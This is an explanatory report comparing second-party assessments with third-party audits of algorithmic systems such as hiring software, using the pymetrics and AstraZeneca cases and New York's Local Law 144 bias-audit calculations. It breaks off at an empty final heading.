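# Second-Party Assessments and Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems

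## What counts as an assessment, an audit and a second party

Second-party assessments and third-party audits are two ways for outsiders to examine an algorithmic system. Such a system is a computer program that makes or supports decisions, together with the people, data and procedures around it. Algorithmic systems rank job applicants, score borrowers and help doctors diagnose disease. In an assessment, the outsiders work for the organisation that builds or uses the system, look for risks and advise on what to do about them. In an audit, they check the system against criteria that neither they nor the organisation set, and report for the benefit of people outside the organisation.

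The people and procedures belong in the definition because a program's effects depend on them. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (Hasan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of hiring software. Whether applicants are treated fairly depends partly on the code that ranks their résumés and partly on the recruiters using the ranking, who may misinterpret it and may not have been trained to use it. The paper grew out of work at BABL AI, a consultancy that sells such assessments, so its authors have direct experience of the work and a stake in it.

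According to Hasan and colleagues, companies often first seek outside help to detect bias. Many algorithmic systems use machine learning, which means that they work out their own rules from data. A system that learned from past hiring decisions may use school names or hobbies as proxies for race or class without anyone at the company knowing. Other companies need outside review to comply with the law. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires an independent "bias audit" of automated hiring tools. Public pressure also matters. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around the field, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and 89% agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only when the public pushes them.

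Many companies would rather not know what an audit would find. The auditors in that survey ranked unwilling organisations and cost as their two biggest barriers. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing firm Parity, told the researchers that company lawyers tend to see some legal protection in not knowing how much a model discriminates. If a company with that worry allows an assessment, it has a reason to prefer private advice to a public verdict.

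### A vocabulary from accounting

People in the field call nearly any close look at an algorithm an "audit". In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen observed that people sometimes use "auditing", "red teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and "impact assessment" as synonyms and sometimes use them for very different activities, so lawmakers can require one without knowing what it involves.

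Carrier and Brown (2021), in *Taxonomy*, tried to stop this by going back to accounting, where an audit is a service with exact duties. They wrote for ForHumanity, a charity that drafts audit rules for AI, and they separated five services: internal audit, audit, assurance, assessment and consulting. Hasan and colleagues (Shea Brown is an author of both papers) work with three:

- An **audit** is an independent evaluation against transparent rules or laws, for the benefit of the public or some other body outside the organisation. It gives a yes-or-no result: the system complies or it does not.
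- An **assurance** is also independent and also serves outsiders, but its result can be a score, a grade or a written judgement.
- An **assessment** is not independent. The organisation's own staff or outside advisers carry it out as a service to the organisation, and it usually ends in recommendations.

Whether an evaluation can give a yes-or-no result depends on how the rule is written. Carrier and Brown give the example of a requirement that all employees complete a training curriculum. An auditor can establish whether they all have. The requirement leaves open whether the training happens in a classroom or online, and an assessor can advise on questions like that. The Principles on AI of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, are looser, so two honest evaluators could grade the same company differently against them. Loose guidelines can become yes-or-no rules, though. In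 2021 ForHumanity was drafting such rules from the British privacy regulator's Children's Code, a set of guidelines that did not yet allow a clear verdict.

The scheme is not entirely consistent. Carrier and Brown treat an audit as a specialised form of assurance, while Hasan and colleagues treat the two as parallel categories, though this difference matters little. A larger problem is that Hasan and colleagues cite the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would require companies to perform and disclose impact assessments, as an example of an audit. A company that examines its own system is not independent of it, so by their own definition this looks like an assessment that must be disclosed.

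Not everyone uses "assurance" in this way. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) described "risk assurance" as open-ended, heavily reliant on judgement and not strictly requiring independence. The category includes both impact assessments and bias audits. Much of what Hasan and colleagues call assessment is therefore assurance in British official usage, where the word does not necessarily mean that an independent body has reached a verdict.

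### Why an audit involves three parties

A job applicant rejected by a hiring program cannot inspect the program. The vendor can, but it has an interest in a favourable finding, so the applicant has little reason to trust what it says. An auditor is useful because it can inspect the program and has no obligation to reach a finding that favours the vendor. Carrier and Brown therefore hold that every audit or assurance contract needs three parties: the practitioner who does the work, the organisation responsible for the system, and the "intended users" of the result, who are often society at large. The practitioner acts on behalf of the intended users, even if the contract is with the organisation.

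An assessment needs only two parties, a client who asks for help and an assessor who gives it. The assessor can therefore teach the client's staff, solve a problem over several rounds, or design the whole assessment around one product. An auditor who did these things would soon be judging its own advice.

Auditors and assessors also differ in their liability. An auditor who wrongly states that a system complies can be liable to the people who relied on the statement. Carrier and Brown cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which was effectively bankrupted by liability over its audits of Enron and WorldCom. In their view, assessors make no such statement to outsiders. They tell the client where it falls short and suggest remedies, and they face no comparable consequence if they are wrong.

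Carrier and Brown argue that a company cannot turn an assessment into an audit by publishing the report, because an audit is performed for the public and a published assessment was still performed for someone else. Hasan and colleagues agree that a published assessment does not give the same assurance of independence and objectivity as an audit. The distinction depends on whom the practitioner was working for when deciding what to test and how to describe the findings.

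Carrier and Brown judged in 2021 that, by that standard, most services that examined AI systems were at best assessment or consulting, whatever their sellers called them. ForHumanity licenses and trains auditors, so it gains from a demanding definition. But the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues is consistent with their judgment on at least one requirement, the public report. The survey asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied documentation of any kind and four supplied results, and several of the others cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

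### Two meanings of "second party"

Hasan and colleagues call the work of outside advisers a second-party assessment. Someone who learned the term from industrial standards would find this puzzling.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the best-known guidance on auditing how organisations manage themselves, and BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) is the current British edition. It defines a first-party audit as one that an organisation conducts on itself, or that someone else conducts on its behalf. A second-party audit is conducted by somebody with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, or by a person acting for that customer. A third-party audit is conducted by an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body or a government agency. A related ISO definition, reproduced in the Estonian-English glossary AKIT,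 is based on "user interest" in the thing under examination, with a note that these labels should not be confused with the parties to a contract. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes a manufacturer auditing its component supplier as the typical second-party audit. It also states that outside consultants who act for the organisation conduct first-party audits.

So if a bank buys credit-scoring software and sends its own people to examine the vendor, they are the second party in ISO's sense. If the vendor hires a consultancy to look for bias in the same software, the consultancy is doing first-party work. (ISO's own usage is not perfectly tidy. The definition in the glossary counts regulators who protect consumers among the second parties, while the auditing guidelines put regulatory authorities with the third.)

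Much writing on algorithms instead uses "second party" for the consultancy. For Costanza-Chock and colleagues, internal teams conduct first-party audits, contractors conduct second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to the target conduct third-party audits. The AI Now Institute, a US research institute, uses the same categories and describes the second group as vendors of "auditing-as-a-service", including the consulting firms PwC and Deloitte. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) adopt the institute's definitions in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. Their third parties include researchers, journalists, regulators, campaign groups and the communities that a system affects. They exclude anyone who has a contract with the developer, because they think contractors may cater to the client and give its product undeserved credibility.

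*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stays much closer to ISO. Its second party is a contractual counterparty, or someone that counterparty hires, and typically checks that the other side has kept to the contract. A public agency that tests a product for bias as part of buying it would be a second party. Its third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to conduct the audit, usually against standards fixed beforehand. A third party can have a contract with the company it audits. One of the paper's examples is a non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to examine the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar (Hasan and colleagues would presumably call this an assessment). Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote both this paper and *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which used the other definition in the same year, so the two definitions don't come from rival groups of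 researchers. Raji, Xu and colleagues concede that the label for a paid consultant is uncertain, and they prefer to look at who selects the auditor, who pays and who gets to see the findings.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit under rigorous protections against conflicts of interest, as is normal in financial auditing. They group outside contractors who lack such protections with internal auditors. Several of them also co-wrote the paper by Hasan and colleagues, and BABL AI performs audits of the kind they describe.

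Suppose a vendor pays a firm to check its hiring tool against the New York law, and the firm sells the vendor nothing else and publishes its conclusion. Raji and colleagues would call the firm a third party, and Lam and colleagues would call it independent if the safeguards were good enough. Hartmann and colleagues would call it a second party because of the contract. The definitions also differ on journalists who test a system from outside. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that a program for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Hartmann and colleagues would class that as a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues, and Lam and colleagues after them, value such work but say that by convention it is not an audit.

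The differences in terminology reflect a substantive disagreement about whether payment by the auditee compromises an auditor's independence or whether rules can protect it. Evidence from other industries bears on this question. Companies care about the answer because the label "third-party audit" has commercial value. The hiring-software company pymetrics had academic contractors examine its code and marketed the result as a third-party audit. Many members of the research community around the conference that accepted the study objected in an open letter that the company had funded the work and that several of its employees were co-authors.

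From here on, this report uses Hasan and colleagues' terms. In a second-party assessment, an organisation engages outsiders to serve it, while in a third-party audit, an independent body checks against set criteria for the benefit of others. Taking a fee for the audit does not by itself make an auditor a second party. Carrier and Brown, whose scheme is the basis for these terms, allow the audit fee but forbid any other income from the auditee.

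Figures on second and third parties depend on how each paper defines the terms. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors lacked access they needed to data or to technical parts of the system, a warning that a contract does not guarantee cooperation. But only 16 respondents called themselves second parties and 11 third parties. The survey also counts any contractor as a second party, including paid auditors whom Hasan and colleagues could count as third parties.

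### Five points of comparison

Assessments and audits differ on five points, and an examination can resemble an audit on some and an assessment on others. Bogen classifies examinations by specificity, from broad exploration to the measurement of a single precise fact, and by independence, from low to high. A journalist's investigation can be very independent and quite open-ended, while a contractor may run one fixed test for a client. Bogen rates the New York audits as medium to high in independence and high in specificity, which makes them good for comparing companies but poor at finding new forms of discrimination.

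Disclosure also varies more than the definitions suggest. Sasha Costanza-Chock told the radio programme Marketplace that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, but Hasan and colleagues agree with each client at the start which parts of the evaluation, if any, to make public. Lam and colleagues require an auditor's results to be public, at least in restricted form, but note that many proposed laws do not require this. The table shows the two types in their pure form, as Carrier and Brown, Hasan and colleagues, and Lam and colleagues describe them.

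| | Second-party assessment | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the work serves** | The client | People outside the auditee, such as the public, users or regulators |
| **Where the criteria come from** | The assessor's own framework and discussion with the client; they can go beyond the law | A law or public standard, independent of both auditor and auditee |
| **Working relationship** | Cooperative: the assessor advises, teaches and adapts the work to the client | At a distance: the auditor examines evidence and does not advise |
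| **Form of the result** | Open-ended: a ranked list of risks, with recommendations | A definite conclusion on whether the system meets the criteria |
| **Who sees it** | The client, which may choose to publish some or all of it | Outsiders, through a public report that may leave out sensitive details |

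## How a second-party assessment is carried out

Hasan and colleagues divide an assessment into two connected parts. In an ethical risk assessment, the assessors work out whom a system could harm, how badly and how often. In a bias assessment, they test whether the system treats some groups worse than others. Hasan and colleagues define harm broadly, including physical injury, financial loss, invasion of privacy, and discrimination that leaves its victim no worse off.

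The assessors developed the procedure through four years of work for clients in several industries. Confidentiality agreements barred them from describing those clients, so they constructed examples that share the main features of the real assessments.

### Agreeing the scope and listing the harms

The assessor and client first negotiate what to publish, which algorithms and datasets to examine, and how much of the client's own testing to reuse. They also choose provisional measures of bias based on the client's needs and a best guess about the likely harms. Because that guess may be wrong, the assessment team revisits the measures after the risk assessment.

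Next the team lists everything that could go wrong. It reads academic work on similar technology and press reports of users' complaints, then talks to customers, users, designers, developers and support staff. Hasan and colleagues wait until the list is finished to rank the harms, so that the team doesn't overlook one that later turns out to matter. The ranking is necessary because clients rarely have the time or money to study every harm.

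The team also lists the stakeholders, meaning anyone whose interests or rights the system could affect. Each list helps the team fill in the other. If the assessors learn which groups a firm's job applicants belong to, they can look for biases against those groups. If they discover that a self-driving car loses track of small bodies behind parked vehicles, they can add children and cyclists to the stakeholders. Hasan and colleagues expect the people a system judges or acts on, such as job applicants or defendants, to face the gravest risks, but they warn assessors not to assume this while making the list.

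### Ranking the harms

To rank the harms, the assessors first group them by the product feature that causes them and ask how much the product needs that feature. If the feature is dispensable, the client can easily remove it. The assessors then multiply the likelihood of each harm by its magnitude. Finally, they repeat the calculation for the closest alternative that doesn't use AI, because that alternative may cause the same harms, as when the recruiters replaced by a hiring program also overlooked good applicants.

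The following example is invented. A firm uses a program that reads applications and ranks the applicants, with the strongest on page one and the rest on page two. The assessors interview the recruiters and find two harms:

- **Harm A:** recruiters never read the applications of qualified people whom the program lists on page two.
- **Harm B:** the program misreads foreign degrees and marks qualified people as unqualified, for this job and for any later one at the firm.

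The assessors score severity from 1 to 5. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens to someone exposed to it. All qualified applicants are exposed to harm A, but only those with a foreign degree are exposed to harm B. Without the program, recruiters would read applications in order of arrival and sometimes stop before reading them all.

| | Severity | Likelihood with the tool | Likelihood without it | Risk with the tool | Risk without it | Added risk |
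|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm A** | 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **Harm B** | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Harm A ranks first in absolute terms, at 0.60 against 0.25 for harm B. But three quarters of harm A's risk would exist without the program, while the program accounts for four fifths of harm B's, so harm B ranks first by added risk. Hasan and colleagues make the comparison to find the risks peculiar to a product, so they would presumably start with harm B. A client that simply wanted to lose fewer good applicants might reasonably start with harm A.

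These numbers are less exact than they look. If the assessors had given harm B a severity of 4, it would still rank first on added risk, but only by 0.16 to 0.15. At a severity of 3, it would no longer rank first. The calculation also leaves out how many people each harm affects, so harm A could do more damage in total if few applicants have foreign degrees. Another team could justify a different ranking, so the client needs to see the reasoning behind the scores.

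An average can also hide who bears the risk. Hasan and colleagues imagine self-driving cars that hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but whose cameras are worse at recognising people of colour. If the remaining collisions disproportionately involve people of colour, assessors should treat the harm as significant even though there are fewer collisions overall. They have to test for such a pattern because an overall likelihood doesn't show it.

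### From the ranking to the tests and back

Assessors can't run every possible test of a hiring program, so they use the risk assessment to choose which ones to run. For harm A, they could compare how many men and how many equally qualified women end up on page two. For harm B, they could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the country of the degree.

The choice of measure also depends on the harm. A false negative is a good applicant whom the program ranks low, and a false positive is a poor applicant whom it ranks high. False negatives matter most if the worry is that the program unfairly shuts people out. A high rate of false positives is also a serious concern in engineering or medicine, where a bad hire can endanger the public. Either way, the assessors need to measure the rates overall and compare them between groups.

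Suitable data are hard to get. They should resemble the data the program processes in real use, include each person's self-reported race and gender, and cover enough people in every group of interest, including combinations such as Black women. The assessors also need a way of knowing which applicants were good that doesn't rely on the firm's past hiring decisions, because those might only show whether the program repeats the recruiters' prejudices. Hasan and colleagues prefer real résumés because artificial ones can differ from them in subtle ways, but small vendors often have too few with the right labels. The assessors then have to write artificial résumés designed to expose particular failures, which they can do only if they already know which failures matter.

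After the risk assessment, the team may propose tests that nobody had thought of at the start. Once the client agrees to them, the scope of the testing and the report is fixed. Without this rule, a client who disliked a result could ask the team to leave that test out.

The team fixes the test data in advance for a similar reason. Suppose the data for the invented firm include 20 qualified women, and the program puts 12 of them, or 60%, on page two. If someone then removes four of those 12 résumés as unusual, the figure falls to 50% (8 of 16), and that person may sincerely believe they were only cleaning up the data. Hasan and colleagues recommend that different people choose the data and run the tests. Their own team was too small for that, so they discussed and approved each dataset before testing began, and allowed later changes only if they repeated the discussion and documented it.

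They are right to claim only that closing the scope preserves "some level of independence", because by that point the client has already had a say in which tests the team will run.

The results then go back into the ranking. In the invented example, suppose that women make up a fifth of the qualified applicants, and that the program puts 60% of them on page two but only 10% of the men. The average is still 20%, exactly as before. For a qualified woman, though, the risk from harm A is now 0.60 × 3 = 1.80. If recruiters without the program would have missed men and women equally often, her risk would have been 0.45, so the program adds 1.35. That is several times the 0.20 that harm B adds for someone with a foreign degree, and harm A returns to the top. For men, the program has actually reduced the risk, from 0.45 to 0.30. (An auditor would probably express the same gap as an impact ratio,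 one group's selection rate divided by another's.)

The assessors can now make recommendations. The firm could find out what pushes women down the ranking and retrain the program. Without changing the program, it could also show all qualified applicants in a single list or require recruiters to open page two. Hasan and colleagues found that harm to users often came from misunderstandings that clear communication could have prevented. They therefore recommend training for staff and users, plain explanations of what a system does, and a person or committee with the authority to oversee the use of AI. A more accurate program will not help applicants who are anxious because they don't know how it judges them.

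### What cooperation buys and what it costs

Harm A shows why the client's cooperation is useful. The assessors learned of the harm by talking to recruiters. Someone with only the program and a set of résumés could have measured who lands on page two, but would not have known that nobody reads that page. An auditor checking a fixed rule about the program's output would have had no reason to ask. The assessors could follow up on what the recruiters told them, whether or not any law mentions it, and then help the firm change its practices.

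Assessors depend on the client's cooperation. Hasan and colleagues report that assessors can miss serious risks in companies whose departments keep to themselves or don't help with the assessment. They ask for a responsive project manager and access to senior officers who can order changes. Even then, the client decides whether to act, and without a serious commitment the advice "may come to nothing". The assessor cannot force changes and usually has no right to tell anyone else about the risks.

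It is hard for outsiders to know what a favourable assessment means. In January 2021 the hiring-software company HireVue announced that its predictions worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", quoting ORCAA, an auditing firm it had hired. As The Markup (2021) reported, ORCAA had examined one hiring test for early-career candidates, not HireVue's whole evaluation process, and critics accused the company of a publicity stunt. HireVue answered that it had made the report publicly available. Both sides had a point, since a narrow report can be accurate and still give customers a much broader impression.

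Confidentiality also makes it hard to judge how well assessments work in general. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from people who sell them, and Hasan and colleagues themselves complain that published case studies are rare. Two of the most detailed case studies are about pymetrics and the drug company AstraZeneca.

### The "cooperative audit" of pymetrics

The pymetrics case provoked the open letter about company funding and shared authorship. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls it a "cooperative audit" because the auditors came from outside the company but had access that normally only insiders have.

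Job applicants who use pymetrics play online games adapted from psychological research. For each employer, pymetrics builds a statistical model that compares an applicant's play with that of the employer's successful staff, usually 50 to 100 people. Before releasing a model, the company tests it on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000. The model passes the test if the lowest pass rate of any demographic group is at least four fifths of the highest, a threshold from US federal guidelines on selecting employees. The company claimed that every model it released had passed.

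A team from Northeastern University examined that claim in the summer of 2020. It checked whether the code calculated the ratio correctly and whether the models used race or gender as inputs. It also looked for ways a client's bad data or an employee's mistake could let a biased model pass the test, and for assumptions in the data preparation that could distort the result.

The two sides agreed beforehand that the team would not question the four-fifths rule as a standard of fairness or test combinations of race and gender. The team also did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, or how the models behaved after employers began using them.

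Within those limits, the team took several steps to stay independent. The university received the money as a grant, which pymetrics paid in full before seeing any findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret, even when they needed technical help from the company's staff. They promised pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem privately before they discussed it in public, but kept the right to publish whatever they found. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page includes the contract, the budget and an agreement in which the lead auditor promised not to work for a competitor.

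The code calculated the ratio correctly, and the models did not use race or gender as inputs. The auditors then acted as a dishonest employer might and supplied false data about its staff. None of their attempts produced a biased model. In some, the software refused to produce a model, and in others it corrected for the bad data.

The auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics employee from skipping the fairness test and releasing a model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They also found that some racial groups had more missing game data than others. The company filled the gaps with the median value, which might have suited some groups better than others. The auditors therefore repeated the fairness test with other methods of filling the gaps, and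 the model still passed.

Wilson and colleagues said they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to the limits on its scope. The auditors' final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, is public except for a section on how pymetrics trains its models, which they removed at the company's request.

The auditors acknowledged that they could not directly check whether the past players in the test group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. If the two groups differed, a model could pass the test and still fail in use. The company said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, which somewhat reassured the auditors, but those later tests were outside the agreed scope.

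A much later study suggests that this mattered. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. When they pooled the applications, all four racial groups they studied met the four-fifths threshold. When they looked at each position separately, as US guidelines require, 10.6% of positions with enough data fell significantly below it for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

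The 2020 audit could still be correct, because the auditors checked a procedure that pymetrics carried out before releasing a model, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants. But most people who hear that a hiring tool has passed a fairness audit probably assume that it is fair to applicants, which the agreed scope did not cover. Clients commonly prefer testing before release. Pratt, who interviewed firms in the field for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, heard that clients request monitoring after release less than any other service.

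### The review at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca published ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020, promising among other things that its systems would be fair, explainable and secure. A year later it hired a large professional services firm to find out how far its staff had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the process for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. They could not name the firm because they had signed a confidentiality agreement with it.

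The review took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work. The reviewers looked at how the company governed AI overall and then at selected projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read documents, but did not examine code or datasets or test any system's output. This puzzled one employee, who did not see what the review had to do with AI.

Mökander and Floridi argue that reviewing a company's procedures requires less access to commercial secrets than testing its code, and can improve systems the company has yet to build. However, they accept that such a review can't verify how a self-learning system will affect people over time. For example, it could show that AstraZeneca had a procedure for checking training data, but not that any particular model was fair.

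The reviewers asked open-ended questions rather than using yes-or-no checklists. According to Mökander and Floridi, the most productive moments came when the reviewers and the company's experts discussed how to measure concepts such as fairness and challenged each other's assumptions.

Most of the difficulties were organisational. Staff could not agree on what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that their team only did "large scale analytics" with standard statistics. The company responded by listing examples of what its rules covered. They applied to an automated statistical test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not to a routine one. The company also had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the reviewers depended on its business units to help choose projects for closer study. A unit with something to hide could presumably have steered them towards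 other projects, although Mökander and Floridi do not report that any did.

Bought-in software was also hard to assess, because a client can give an assessor access only to what the client itself controls. The principles required inclusive training data, but neither AstraZeneca nor the reviewers could fully see the data that its suppliers had used. One employee had asked a partner for such data and had not received it.

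Managers talked to their teams about the principles because they knew that the reviewers were coming, and business units set up procedures so that they would have something to show. Some staff worried that preparing for the review was becoming an end in itself. Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the process and did not measure its effects, so it is unknown whether any of this made the company's systems fairer or safer. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the paper discloses. A later account, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), describes the review as a source of valuable feedback, but some of its authors had helped to run the company's AI governance.

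Both pymetrics and AstraZeneca described the work as an audit. On the five points of comparison, the two cases look quite different.

| | pymetrics | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the work serves** | pymetrics, which wanted a report for its customers, and later the public | The company's own decision-makers |
| **Where the criteria come from** | Federal guidelines, as pymetrics interpreted them | The company's own ethical principles |
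| **Working relationship** | Close access, but secret tests and payment in advance | Joint discussion of problems and improvements |
| **Form of the result** | A pass, with stated limits | Open-ended feedback |
| **Who sees it** | Anyone, apart from confidential technical details | The company; outsiders know of it through academic studies |

AstraZeneca's review was an assessment in every respect, even though an outside firm carried it out. The pymetrics case is harder to classify. Its secret tests, definite verdict and public report are features of an audit, but pymetrics helped decide which questions the auditors would ask, and the auditors used the company's own interpretation of the guidelines as their standard.

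### Assessments of generative AI

Both cases predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. More recent examples come from Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation, a government-backed non-profit, ran a pilot in 2025. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Some organisations found their own testers, and the foundation matched others. Nearly all the applications were already in use, mostly with people supervising them. The foundation published a case study of each application in May 2025.

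The pilot has the main features of second-party assessment. The testers had no settled standard to check against, because norms for testing such applications were still emerging and one of the pilot's aims was to help codify them. They had to consider what each application was for. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a hospital can tolerate fewer errors in a clinical tool than a shop can in a customer-service chatbot. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the organisers also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. Hasan and colleagues similarly found that they could not choose a sensible test until they understood what might go wrong.

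The pilot was much more open than most private assessments, with 17 published case studies. But participation was voluntary, and organisations that expected embarrassing results had good reason not to take part.

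## How a third-party audit against set criteria is carried out

An auditor needs a settled standard before starting work, unlike the testing firms in Singapore's pilot. Lam and colleagues, who perform audits at BABL AI, call their method a criterion audit. They define it as an independent, external, criteria-based evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a published standard.

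The criteria turn the framework into conditions that an auditor can check, such as whether the company calculated the selection rate for women from the past year's applications. Each criterion should let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence, and a system complies only if it meets all the criteria.

Lam and colleagues require four features:

- The criteria are standardised and public, so that readers of the report can see what the auditor checked.
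- The audit measures compliance with a particular framework, or provides assurance against it. It is not a general search for problems.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and follow professional rules on ethics and quality.
- The results are public, at least in a restricted form.

The field does not yet have the third feature. Some training courses exist, but Lam and colleagues acknowledge that auditors still learn largely on the job. On a strict reading, then, perhaps no one, including BABL AI, has yet performed a complete criterion audit.

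Lam and colleagues refer to ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial information. The standard lists five qualities that criteria should have. They should be relevant to the decisions of the people who rely on the result, and complete enough not to omit anything likely to affect those decisions. They should be reliable, meaning that different auditors would reach similar results in similar circumstances. They should also be neutral and understandable.

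It is hard for criteria to have all five qualities at once. "The program selects women at at least four fifths of the rate for men" is a very reliable criterion, because anyone with the data can check it. But it is far from complete, since a program could meet it and still reject every applicant with a disability.

### The five steps

The auditor first scopes the system, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what it does, how people use it and whether the company has already tested it for bias. Unlike an assessor, the auditor does not need to negotiate what to look for, because the criteria already specify it.

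Next, the auditee submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor reviews them, requests more documents or interviews staff where there are gaps, and forms a preliminary opinion.

The third step is to verify the evidence, because the auditor can't tell from the company's documents alone whether they are accurate. The auditor might examine communication logs or watch an employee repeat a calculation during an interview. The auditor finalizes the opinion only after this step.

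The auditor then publishes a report. At a minimum, it states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It can also describe the scope, the auditor's independence and the level of assurance, which may be "reasonable" (high, though not absolute) or "limited" (lower, based on less checking). The auditee may read a draft, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions.

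Finally, the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

These steps still leave a lot to judgement. The auditor has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the company's reasons for its choices are good, and whether the company is trying to mislead. Lam and colleagues therefore want auditors to know both the technical subject and the methods of financial auditing.

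### What the auditor's opinion can be

Financial auditors issue one of four standard opinions. An unqualified opinion, often called a clean opinion, means the accounts are fairly presented. A qualified opinion means they are fairly presented except for a problem the auditor describes. An adverse opinion means they are not fairly presented. In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor declines to give a view, usually for lack of evidence, and explains why. Investors know what each opinion means and can act on it.

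Algorithm audits have no widely accepted set of outcomes. The closest is the set used for audits of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Many other laws don't specify any outcomes. Lam and colleagues warn that even a plain pass or fail can be hard to interpret if readers don't share an understanding of what passing requires.

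The option to issue a disclaimer seems especially useful in audits of algorithms, because auditors often lack data on the people a system was used to judge. Without that option, an auditor who cannot tell whether a system complies may feel pressure to pass it.

### Testing the system or checking the company's tests

An auditor can obtain evidence through direct assessment, which means testing the system or interviewing the people it affects, or through indirect verification, which means checking how well the company did its own testing. Lam and colleagues allow either method or a mixture, but they base their own procedure on indirect verification.

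One argument for having an outside auditor review a company's own tests, rather than run new ones, is that it can save time when the company runs hundreds of algorithms. Another is that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the critical distance to judge whether the tests were rigorous, so it is better for one party to test and another to judge. Financial auditing has a similar division of labour, in which the company prepares the accounts and the auditor checks them.

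The argument has some merit, but indirect verification only partly solves the problem, because the company tests its own product and has a stronger interest in a good result than the auditor does. Lam and colleagues concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

In the pymetrics case, the Northeastern team had direct access to the code and found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the fairness test. An auditor who had seen only the results of completed tests could easily have missed this. Indirect verification probably works best when the criteria require the auditor to repeat at least some of the company's tests.

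### Local Law 144 and its calculation

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to programs that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a program meets that description under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement.

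An employer that uses such a program must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the program. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The city places these duties on employers because it has little power over software vendors based elsewhere.

If a program selects candidates, the audit reports the share of each group that it selects. If the program scores them, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In both cases, a group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them.

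In the following invented case, a program screens 350 applicants.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| **Women** | 150 | 33 | 22% | 0.73 |

The ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73, which is below the four-fifths guideline of 0.80. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, although they call this guideline a rule of thumb and it is not the legal test for discrimination. If the program had selected three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

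With numbers this small, the gap could be due to chance. The usual check is a z-test, which divides the difference between the two rates by the amount they would typically differ if the program treated men and women alike:

- The program selected 93 of the 350 applicants, so the overall rate is p = 0.266.
- The standard error is √(p × (1 − p) × (1/200 + 1/150)) = √(0.266 × 0.734 × 0.01167) = 0.0477.
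- The test statistic is z = (0.30 − 0.22) / 0.0477 = 1.68.

Significance at the conventional 5% level requires a z of at least 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed, in either direction, about 9% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant, even though the ratio falls below the guideline.

The two results can differ because the ratio measures how large the gap is, while the z-test measures how confident one can be that the gap isn't due to chance. With the same rates and twice as many applicants, z would be 2.37, which is significant. A very large employer could have the opposite result. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied and the program selected 30% of the men and 28% of the women, the ratio would easily pass at 0.93, but z would be about 3.1, which is also significant.

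### What different people would do with a ratio of 0.73

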